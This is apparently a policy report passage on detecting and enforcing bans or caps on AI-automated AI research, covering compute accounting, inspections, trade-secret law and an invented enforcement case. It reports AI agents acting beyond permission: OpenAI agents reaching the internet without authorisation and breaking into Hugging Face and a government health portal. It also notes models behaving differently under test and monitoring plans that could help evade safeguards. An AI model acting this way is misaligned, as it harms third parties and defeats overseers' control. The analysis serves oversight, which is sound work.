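The totals are uncertain too. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, research and development would come to $6 billion. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. As a check, Epoch AI compared the figures with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. The comparison would imply a plausible margin of about 50% on inference.

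Outsiders can link only about a tenth of the research spending to a released product. This is the most important result for detection, because prohibited research could be hidden among ordinary experiments in the remaining $4.5 billion. The share was also small at two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The filings gave a reliable total for each company but no breakdown by purpose.

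Changes in how a developer splits its compute between research and customers are also easy to misread. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, whereas research had taken more than 70% the year before. OpenAI's research compute still grew, but its compute for serving customers grew faster. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projected rise in research compute spending from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

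Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips a company has. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. From this, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The width of that range is nearly twice the entire stock of the imaginary company in the earlier compute account. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calls its assumption that DeepMind uses about half of Google's chips a "first-pass guess".

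Even these estimates depend partly on cooperation, since OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. If it stopped, analysts would have to rely more on financial filings and satellite images of data centers. An image can show that a company has built a data center, but not whether the company is using the chips inside to serve customers or to run research agents.

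### The test for unexplained capability gains

Another approach is to test whether a company's models have improved more than they should have. Scher proposes this for a treaty that restricts both compute and research. If everyone complied, models would largely stop improving, so a clear gain would suggest that someone had broken one of the restrictions.

The test suits a ban on AI-driven development less well, because people could still lawfully improve models. An inspector would first have to predict how much progress to expect from the known compute, data and staff:

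**Unexplained gain = measured capability − predicted capability**

If an inspector predicts that a new model will score 60 on a test, give or take 10, and it scores 68, the eight unexplained points are within the margin of error. Scher acknowledges that real predictions are also poor. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train, so an inspector who based the prediction on final training runs would have wrongly found GPT-5 suspicious. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, but outsiders can't measure experiments directly.

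Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform differently than in normal use. If a model scores lower, an inspector could miss a real gain. The inspector also needs access to the model, and a company that used AI for prohibited research would see the gains first in models it had not released. Access before release would help, but not with models the company never intended to release or disclose.

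Scher ranks this test eleventh of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations and considers it most useful where authorities can see little else. A surprising score would justify further investigation but could not prove a breach.

### How OpenAI's incidents came to light

The attack on Hugging Face and related incidents in 2026 show how long events inside a developer can stay hidden. The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz's *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026).

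| What happened | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff noticed agents using the internet without permission | Late May | August 26, from OpenAI |
| Agents broke into an Australian government health data portal | June | September 23, from Australia's prime minister |
| A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue | June 27 | August 26, from OpenAI |
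| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 16, from Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 |

OpenAI itself was slow to understand what had happened. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on July 19, it traced the break-in to its own agents the next day. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, says that OpenAI identified its own products as responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

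That first statement described one of the two models involved as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI added that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Its August report identified this prototype as the main driver of the break-in. Outsiders therefore learned about a model more capable than OpenAI's public ones through its attack on another company rather than through a reporting requirement.

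The known number of incidents kept growing. By September 25, OpenAI, outside researchers and the Australian prime minister had disclosed more than 15, and Seetharaman and colleagues reported that outsiders had found many of them. A week later, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The California Attorney General's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control. It may use a different definition, and some of these may never have affected anyone outside the company, but the public had probably heard of only a minority of them by late September.

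Outside researchers found some of the activity through traces on public websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave his own agent data from the wiki incident and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the earlier agents used. His online group says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Inspectors could use the same technique to find research agents that leave messages online, but it would stop working if the company cut off its agents' internet access. The technique shows only that agents were active, so inspectors would still need internal records to learn whether the agents were building a new model.

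State officials had trouble getting information from OpenAI even with subpoenas. In their complaint, they allege that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against the practices it considers unlawful and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified.

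Concealment may not explain all of the delay. Some of the agents' actions went unnoticed inside OpenAI for months, and Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behavior only when the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look. A company's statement that it knows of no violations is therefore weak evidence unless the company has searched its logs. But Seetharaman and colleagues also report that people familiar with OpenAI's review called it locked down and shaped by lawyers. Reuters had earlier reported that lawyers discouraged investigators from widening the review, a claim OpenAI denies.

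### Finding covert projects

A covert project has no public models or accounts to study, so governments would have to rely on informants and intelligence agencies. Agencies could intercept messages and trace hiring and chip rentals, and Scher suggests that they also interview researchers and people close to them. Agencies could run sting operations too, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project or as chip buyers. Some violators might give themselves away by publishing their results for ideological reasons.

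Intelligence agencies have a mixed record of detecting secret weapons programmes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large undeclared enrichment programme, part of it at a site they had visited. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. American and British agencies later penetrated the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, and this helped expose Libya's weapons programme. But the United States and Britain also went to war in 2003 over Iraqi chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist. An enforcer of an AI treaty would have to guard against false alarms as well as missed projects.

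Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than weapons programmes were, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would draw 140 megawatts, enough to require a large grid connection. Eight H100s would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and would fit in an ordinary office. Their power use would not distinguish them from other equipment.

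If agencies suspected a particular building, they would need a legal way to enter it. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal. No country has ever used that power. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START also forbade each side to interfere with the other's remote monitoring, such as by satellite. Satellites can find a new data center but not a few servers in an office.

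A ban would still make covert work less common. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. That guess depends on credible enforcement, and capable AI systems could make the remaining effort more productive.

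## Protecting trade secrets and security when practices are disclosed

Developers keep the better evidence about their research private, so outsiders have to estimate it from electricity use and release dates. Some of the reasons for this secrecy are good, since careless disclosure could help rivals, spies and anyone else who wanted to automate AI research.

### What developers could lose

Suppose the imaginary company with 500,000 H100-equivalents had to publish its full compute account, and the share used for post-training rose from 15% to 30% in one quarter. Rivals would learn that the company had probably found something worth doubling that share for, and roughly where to look for it. Chan and colleagues warn that compute figures reveal how a company's resources compare with its competitors' and how productive its research is. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing their pre-training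 compute in 2024. Charnock and colleagues add that such details could alert rivals to a new pre-training run long before the model's release.

Experiment records can be worth even more. If a lab tried 50 methods and 45 failed, a rival with the log could skip the failures. Since many past innovations came from small experiments, a thief might not need a large cluster to build on the logged work.

Disclosing permission lists and monitoring plans could show an attacker which agents to hijack. Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned model could use the same information to evade its safeguards.

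Disclosure could defeat the purpose of a ban. An account of automated research detailed enough for an inspector to judge may also be detailed enough for another lab or a covert project to copy. If companies must publish whatever they find about their own practices, some may also stop examining them closely.

### The breach of a regulator's files

Confidential filing solves these problems only if the regulator can protect the files. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks, ran an online tool where chemical plants reported their dangerous substances, security weaknesses and site protection plans. In January 2024 an intruder got into the tool through flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software. Less than a week earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with Ivanti flaws.

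The intruder appears to have had access for two days, according to government documents that Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) attached to a letter to the agency. The tool also held personal data on 506,191 people whom the plants had submitted for vetting. CISA had encrypted this data but kept copies of the keys in the same environment. It believed the intruder could not have seen them. CISA found no evidence that the data was stolen, but the system was so outdated that it could not rule out theft with high confidence.

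Much of this data had little remaining use because the chemical-security programme's legal authority had lapsed in July 2023, six months before the breach, but CISA still held the files.

A database of agent permissions and compute accounts from every frontier developer would be an attractive target, and a state emergency office is unlikely to have better defences than CISA. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the developers' own defences at roughly level 3 of 5 on a RAND scale, enough to stop criminal gangs but not well-resourced states. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. A capable state might therefore be able to steal the records from each developer separately, but a central database would let it steal them all at once.

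### Sorting the information

The table groups Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics by their sensitivity ratings, and its last column suggests who could receive each group.

| Sensitivity | Metrics | What they could reveal | Suitable recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | AI research tests; staff views | Little that helps a competitor | The public |
| Low to moderate | Comparison with people; oversight red-teaming; misalignment tests; compute efficiency; researcher time | Gaps in monitoring, standing against rivals, research priorities | The public in summary; the regulator in detail |
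| Moderate | Capital share | The basic structure of research spending | The regulator |
| Moderate to high | Oversight retrospectives; subversion incidents; headcount and performance; permission lists | Security weaknesses, salaries, research plans | The regulator in summary; auditors in detail |
| High | High-stakes decisions; distribution of compute | Strategy, decision-making, total resources | Inspectors, preferably on the company's premises |

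Unfortunately, the two most sensitive metrics are also the most useful ones for enforcing a ban or a cap.

The ratings also mix commercial harm with embarrassment. Publishing incidents in which AI systems tried to undermine research could reveal a vulnerability, but it could also just make customers lose confidence in the product. Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of disclosure can fully protect a company whose practices would worry its regulator. Such a company has reason to resist inspection, but a legislature should not treat this as a good reason to exempt it.

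### What the law protects

Under US federal and California law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An unpublished training method would normally qualify. The fact that an agent launched one experiment without approval is much less likely to qualify, because competitors would gain little from knowing it. Federal law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected crime or other violation of law. An engineer could therefore give a regulator the relevant agent log on those terms without being liable for disclosing the secrets in it.

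California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted original for five years (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

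Two months after California's AI safety law passed, companies were still working out how to protect their trade secrets under it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Martinez points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents, and that developers often hold other firms' secrets under nondisclosure agreements. A developer therefore can't rely on this right to leave a supplier's secrets out of a confidential filing.

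Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to confidential reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption covers only certain kinds of report, so a new law that required companies to file agent logs would need its own exemption. Becker's bill would instead have companies publish their compute figures every month. It would limit the harm from disclosure by using three broad categories, which would not reveal the shift from 15% to 30% in post-training.

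Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it. A similar deletion rule might have removed much of the data in CISA's chemical database before it was breached.

The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that information can qualify as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year.

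### Constitutional limits

If a legislature makes companies' trade secrets public, the government may have to compensate the companies, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. The case concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed that such data would be kept confidential, so disclosing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking of property. After 1978, the law explicitly allowed the agency to disclose some of the data. Monsanto had no such claim for later submissions because it knew the terms when it applied to sell its products.

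An AI law should therefore state, before companies file anything, what the regulator may publish. Even with that notice, a court may block publication. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, although the companies had clear warning. Confidential inspection carries less risk because the secret keeps most of its value if rivals never see it.

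The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say, and courts are most likely to uphold rules that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it had blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content, even though companies would have given those assessments to the state in confidence.

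xAI has used both arguments against an AI law. In December 2025 it sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, claiming that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not identified anything distinctive about its datasets that the law would expose.

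These rulings favour reports of plain facts, such as chip-hours, model names and dates of first use, which are also the easiest for an inspector to check. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk are closer to the opinions that troubled the appeals court.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

Chan and colleagues suggest reporting industry-wide totals for some sensitive metrics, but totals can't show an enforcer which company broke a rule. SB 53 requires the emergency office to report anonymised totals for safety incidents each year from January 2027. Totals also hide little when an industry has few companies. For example, if five companies of equal size use a reported average of 20% of their compute for internal agents, one that uses 30% can work out that the other four average 17.5%.

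Tiered access keeps the individual figures but shows them to fewer people. The public might see a summary, while the regulator sees each company's figures and a few auditors see the raw records. Charnock and colleagues would also delay publishing some facts, such as which model family an internal model belongs to, until they matter less to rivals. With tiered access, the public has to trust people whose evidence it can't see, as with METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

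Inspectors could read agent logs in a secure reading room, so that the regulator has no copy for a hacker to steal. In American patent cases, the other side's experts often read source code this way, on a supervised computer with no internet connection, and may print only a limited number of pages. However, inspectors couldn't search millions of sessions with their own software unless the company allowed it on the machine, and they might have only their notes if the company later disputed a finding.

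Governments could also require auditors to hold security clearances. The background checks would make it harder for a spy to become an auditor, but they can take months and would shrink an already small pool of experts. They would also give the government a way to exclude auditors it disliked. Clearances also wouldn't prevent an honest auditor from remembering one company's methods while inspecting another.

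Automated review can limit disclosure further if the software reports only a verdict, as Scher proposes for code. But a series of verdicts can reveal a secret. If an inspector can repeatedly ask whether internal agents used more than a given percentage of compute, seven yes-or-no answers would reveal the share to the nearest percentage point, because each answer halves the range. Companies would want a limit on the number of questions, which would make it harder for inspectors to follow up on unexpected findings. A company accused of a breach would also need a way to contest the verdict, for instance by showing the disputed record to a judge in private.

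### Sealing records for later inspection

Reading rooms and automated review leave the records with the company, which could alter them before anyone looks. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by fixing the contents in advance, like a sealed envelope that the company opens only if an inspector asks.

Suppose the imaginary company must record its agents' compute use every day:

1. On July 1 the company writes, "Internal agents used 2,400,000 chip-hours today", and adds a long random number.
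2. A standard program turns the text and the random number into a 64-character hash, the kind of fingerprint that protects a signed ledger. The company sends only this fingerprint to the regulator, who can't work backwards from it to the text.
3. In October an inspector chooses July 1 for checking, and the company hands over the text and the random number.
4. The inspector runs the same program. If the company has changed 2,400,000 to 1,100,000, the new fingerprint will not match the one from July.

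The random number stops anyone from guessing the record. The company's 500,000 chips provide 12 million chip-hours a day, so without the random number an official could try every whole number up to 12 million and see which one produced the fingerprint. An ordinary computer could do this in seconds.

One fingerprint can also cover a million agent sessions. The company combines the sessions' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. To open a single session, it gives the inspector that session and about 20 other fingerprints, from which the inspector can recalculate the final one. The other 999,999 sessions stay private. A more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could show that a quarter's 92 sealed daily figures total less than a cap without opening any of them. It would be far harder to use on a question such as whether a person or an agent designed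 an experiment.

A company can commit to a false record, just as it can sign a false ledger. But it would have to decide to lie on July 1, before it knew which dates an inspector would choose or what an insider might report. It could also claim to have lost the random number, so the law would need to treat any record that a company can't open as a violation in itself.

### When secrecy hides a violation

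Critics of developers' secrecy can reply that a redaction that protects a method can also conceal a breach. Suppose a company redacts the number of experiments that agents launched without approval and calls it "a commercially sensitive research metric". Readers can't tell whether the number was 14 or 1,400. SB 53 requires the company to give a reason but sets out no routine process for checking it. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that enforcing the law will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

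There is little public evidence on how companies have used redactions under SB 53. The best evidence comes from the voluntary reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. In the first review, before the law took effect, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. The reviews give no sign of abuse, but they cover only one company, which chose to allow outside review.

Omissions may be a bigger problem than redactions. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report on automated research, and METR did not review whether the company was right to leave out the unpublished evidence behind it. SB 53 requires companies to explain their redactions, so a company can avoid this duty by writing a document vague enough to need none.

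Companies have complied with AB 2013 in fairly general terms. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted the required summaries of their training data, but neither had identified specific datasets. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left details of an internal system called "Model 2" unclear. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested that it could be specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

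Developers have good reason to keep many details from the public and from rivals, but not from an inspector who can read them securely. A law could let companies redact the public version while an independent reviewer compares it with the original and states whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted something close to this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), giving METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier reviews.

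### Misuse of inspection powers

Inspectors with full access can misuse what they learn. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government inspecting a foreign AI developer would be similarly tempted to collect the developer's methods. A domestic agency that could both inspect a company and withhold its licence, as under Khanna's bill, could threaten the company over something unrelated, such as how its chatbot answers political questions.

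Disclosure can also expose employees' private information. Scher ranks monitoring software on researchers' work devices third among the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. Many employers already use such software, but giving outside inspectors oversight of it would be new. The software could record private messages, union organising or an engineer's contact with a journalist. Scher suggests analysing the data automatically to protect privacy, but this helps only if officials can't easily search the underlying records.

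Independent approval would limit some of these abuses. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches under a treaty. The US Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that police could not demand hotels' guest records without giving the owners a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An AI law could give companies the same chance while ordering them to preserve their records until the objection is decided.

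Each day, the regulator could also seal a log of its inspectors' searches, using the same fingerprints it requires from companies. If an employee who had criticised the government suspected that an official had searched for her name, a court could open the log and check.

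## Combining the evidence into a finding

A regulator will usually have to decide on partial evidence, such as an inexact account of compute use, a gap in the logs, or a tip from someone who saw only part of a project. Its decisions will be more consistent if it settles beforehand how large a breach it must catch, how reliably, and how soon.

### Detection goals from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has worked with such goals for decades. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

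The IAEA's 2001 edition also gives figures for reliability and speed. The agency planned its accounting checks to have a 90% chance of noticing a diversion where it wanted a high probability of detection, and a 20% chance where a low probability was enough. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. It aimed to detect a sudden diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. The agency now sets performance targets country by country.

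The table adapts these goals to a compute cap and a waiting period. The figures in the last two columns are illustrative.

| Goal | Fresh plutonium | Compute cap | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to catch | 8 kg | 3 percentage points above the cap | Early use of a new model in 1 of every 1,000 agent sessions |
| Chance of detection | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Time allowed | One month | One month | One week |

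The three-point margin comes from the error in the compute account. Suppose the error in the measured share has a standard deviation of one percentage point. To keep false alarms to 5%, the regulator must ignore any reading less than 1.6 points above the cap. A company must then be about 2.9 points over the cap to have a 90% chance of triggering the alarm.

A company that stayed one point over the cap would trigger the monthly alarm in only about a quarter of months. The IAEA faces the same problem with "protracted" diversion, in which a country removes small amounts that add up. A test on the twelve-month average would catch the company about 97% of the time if each month's error is independent. If the company undercounts the same category every month, the errors will not cancel out.

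For the waiting period, auditors' standard sampling formula requires checking about 2,300 random sessions for a 90% chance of detecting a breach, but only 223 for a 20% chance. Twelve monthly checks, each with a 20% chance, would together have a 93% chance of catching a breach that continued all year, though perhaps not until most of the year had passed.

The hardest goal to set is how quickly a violation must be detected. The IAEA's time limits reflect how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, so even the one-month limit could be too slow for plutonium metal. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how long a new model needs to make a useful improvement to its successor, and that time probably shrinks as models improve.

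Monthly reports make this worse. If a company starts using a model illegally on October 1 and files its October report on November 10, and evaluators then need two weeks, the regulator learns of the breach after 54 days. By then the company may already have replaced that model with a newer one. To meet a one-week goal, the state would need daily access to the logs and notice on the day a new model first reaches a company's agents.

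The IAEA also divides each route to a bomb into steps, because inspectors can stop a country at any step. A company that breaks the waiting period must connect the new model to its agents, have them write training code, and use that code in the successor's training run. A large run can last months, so a monthly report might still reveal the last step in time to stop the run.

### An invented case

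Suppose the imaginary company with 500,000 H100-equivalents operates under a law that limits AI-driven AI development to 12% of its compute each month. The law also bars the company for 60 days from using a new model to help train other models.

The October report's totals add up, and the chief executive has signed it. In it, internal inference accounts for 10% of compute, or 36 million chip-hours, up from 5% in September. An annex shows that one post-training team has no approvals on file for 40 of its 260 experiment launches. On November 12 an engineer reports that the team's agents have been using a new model, code-named Heron, since October 5. The company finished training Heron on October 2, so the waiting period runs until December 1.

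The state can estimate the chance of a breach with likelihood ratios. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears at companies that break the rule than at companies that comply. Suppose 5% of developers are in breach in a typical month, internal inference doubles three times as often at those companies, and insider tips are four times as common there. The calculation uses odds, the chance of a breach divided by the chance of compliance:

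**Updated odds = (5 ÷ 95) × 3 × 4 = 0.63**

Odds of 0.63 equal a probability of 0.63 ÷ 1.63, or about 39%. The orderly report barely changes this, because a company that cheats will usually file an orderly report too.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent. The tip is independent if the engineer saw Heron at work. If she only noticed the rise in internal inference on a company dashboard and guessed the reason, her tip repeats the same signal.

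The missing approvals are a clearer example of overlap, because they come from the same company records as the doubled inference. Suppose missing approvals are also three times as common at companies in breach (30% against 10%). But the company moved to a new job scheduler in October, and such a move could both mislabel jobs as internal inference and lose approvals. Among companies whose internal inference doubles, approvals might therefore be missing at 25% of those that comply and 35% of those in breach. In that case, the missing approvals should be given a ratio of only 1.4 (35 ÷ 25).

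| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
| Internal inference doubled | 3 | 14% |
| Insider's tip | 4 | 39% |
| Missing approvals, wrongly treated as independent | 3 | 65% |
| Missing approvals, allowing for the shared cause | 1.4 | 47% |

The difference could matter in court, because American civil cases generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and treating the approvals as independent would raise the estimate above 50%.

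The starting estimate matters just as much. The first two signals raise a starting estimate of 1% to 11%, and one of 20% to 75%. No regulator has enforced a cap like this, so nobody has measured the base rate or the ratios. The calculation is useful for deciding which company to investigate first and for exposing evidence counted twice, but it should not be the basis for a penalty.

### From the tip to a decision

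On November 13 the state orders the company to preserve its records. It then requests job schedules, agent logs, launch approvals and model access dates for four teams, so that the request does not point to the engineer.

Investigators next check the company's compute use against its agent logs. Of the 36 million chip-hours, 14 million went to sales and customer-support staff, who had just received agents of their own. This explains most of the increase, so the signal that first drew attention to the company was innocent. Another 3 million chip-hours have no matching log. Investigators count them all towards the cap because a company could hide prohibited work there, just as the IAEA watches for countries that hide a diversion in "material unaccounted for". Adding the remaining 19 million chip-hours and 8.3 million for experiments that agents launched brings the total to 30.3 million, or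 8.4% of the company's compute, which is well below the cap.

The investigators then draw 600 of the team's 40,000 October sessions at random. In four of them, agents used Heron to edit training code. This suggests about 270 such sessions in all, with a plausible range of roughly 70 to 680. They separately look up the sessions the engineer named, because adding those to the random sample would inflate the estimate.

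They interview everyone on the team, including the engineer, so that hers does not stand out. The team's manager says that the move to the new scheduler lost the approvals and that staff were only testing Heron. But the move ended on October 9, while the gaps continue until October 30. The launch record for the next flagship model also lists code from two of the four sessions, which an ordinary test would not explain.

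Scher suggests lie detection as an extra check in interviews, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He thinks even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. Lie detection would add little here because the documents already contradict the manager's account.

The state finds that the company complied with the cap, broke the waiting period and failed to keep required approvals. The date of the saved model, the four sessions and the launch record establish each part of the waiting period breach, so that finding no longer depends on likelihood ratios.

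### The cost of each mistake

If the state had halted all of the company's internal agents on November 12, it would have stopped a lot of lawful work. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 36 million chip-hours a month are worth $72 million. The halt would also have affected safety researchers, who use the same agents to test models and look for dangerous behavior. A public accusation over the cap would have been false, and the company could have lost customers and investors before anyone corrected it.

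A missed breach is harder to reverse. By the time the state noticed, Heron's code might be part of a finished successor, and the company would keep what it had learned even if it deleted the model. Rivals that suspected the breach would also have less reason to obey the law.

If the chance of a breach is 39%, the regulator would be wrong to order a halt 61% of the time, so a halt makes sense only if letting a real breach continue would do at least 1.6 times as much harm as stopping lawful work (61 ÷ 39). At 5%, the harm would have to be 19 times as great. People who fear a rapid loss of control over AI would support a halt even at 5%, while people who expect little harm from a few early sessions would oppose one even at 39%. This disagreement matters less for narrower measures, such as blocking Heron from training code for five days, which would stop the suspected breach and leave the other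 agents running.

The evidence required should therefore rise with the cost of being wrong:

| Step | Evidence that should trigger it | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | One signal without a clear explanation | Order the company to preserve records and answer questions within ten days |
| Inspection | Signals from two separate sources, or an answer that the records contradict | Arrive at short notice, copy logs and interview staff |
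| Temporary halt | Direct evidence of a breach that is still under way | Block one model or team for a few days, with prompt review by a judge |
| Penalty | Records that prove every part of the breach, after the company has replied | Fine the company or restrict its licence |

In the invented case, the doubled inference justified an inquiry, and the tip justified an inspection. Inquiries should normally stay private because false alarms are likely even when every company complies. With a 5% false alarm rate per check, monthly checks on five compliant companies would produce about three false alarms a year.

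### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar series of steps. A member state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also ask through the Executive Council, which oversees compliance at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that administers the treaty. If the doubt is not resolved within 60 days, the state can request a special meeting of all members.

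Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can instead demand a challenge inspection at any point. The OPCW must give the accused country at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive, and the country then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site. That may be quick enough for a chemical plant, but a company could delete its agent logs in minutes. Short-notice inspections would work for AI only if the regulator already held copies of the logs or their sealed fingerprints.

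The voting rules make it easier to start an inspection than to find a country in breach. An inspection request goes ahead unless 31 of the Council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to block it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Most other important decisions, including those on compliance, need 28 votes in favour. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the vote to block. If the Council later decides that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

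No country has requested a challenge inspection, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) reports that the OPCW successfully handled many other problems through informal clarification, technical help and deadlines for correction. Trapp thinks this worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria, after which the OPCW's decision-making bodies became polarised.

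In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after an attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one target and argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

The OPCW eventually investigated Syria by other means. In 2020 its investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that government forces were responsible for attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The finding took more than three years. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, citing changed circumstances (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

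An industry body that judged its own members' AI research would have the same conflict of interest that the OPCW's Executive Council now has over Sudan. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the Council is examining chemical weapons allegations against Sudan, which has a seat on it until May 2027. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, cites *Washington Post* reporting that the Sudanese authorities secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons and drew up a list of targets. The OPCW's head said in November that several countries had requested explanations under Article IX, and she offered Sudan technical help with an investigation.

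The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged members to set a precedent for challenge inspections and specify which rights a violator could lose. An AI regulator could do both from the start. If it inspected every large developer at short notice once or twice a year, on random dates, a visit would not amount to an accusation. It could then inspect a company after a tip without revealing that anyone had come forward.
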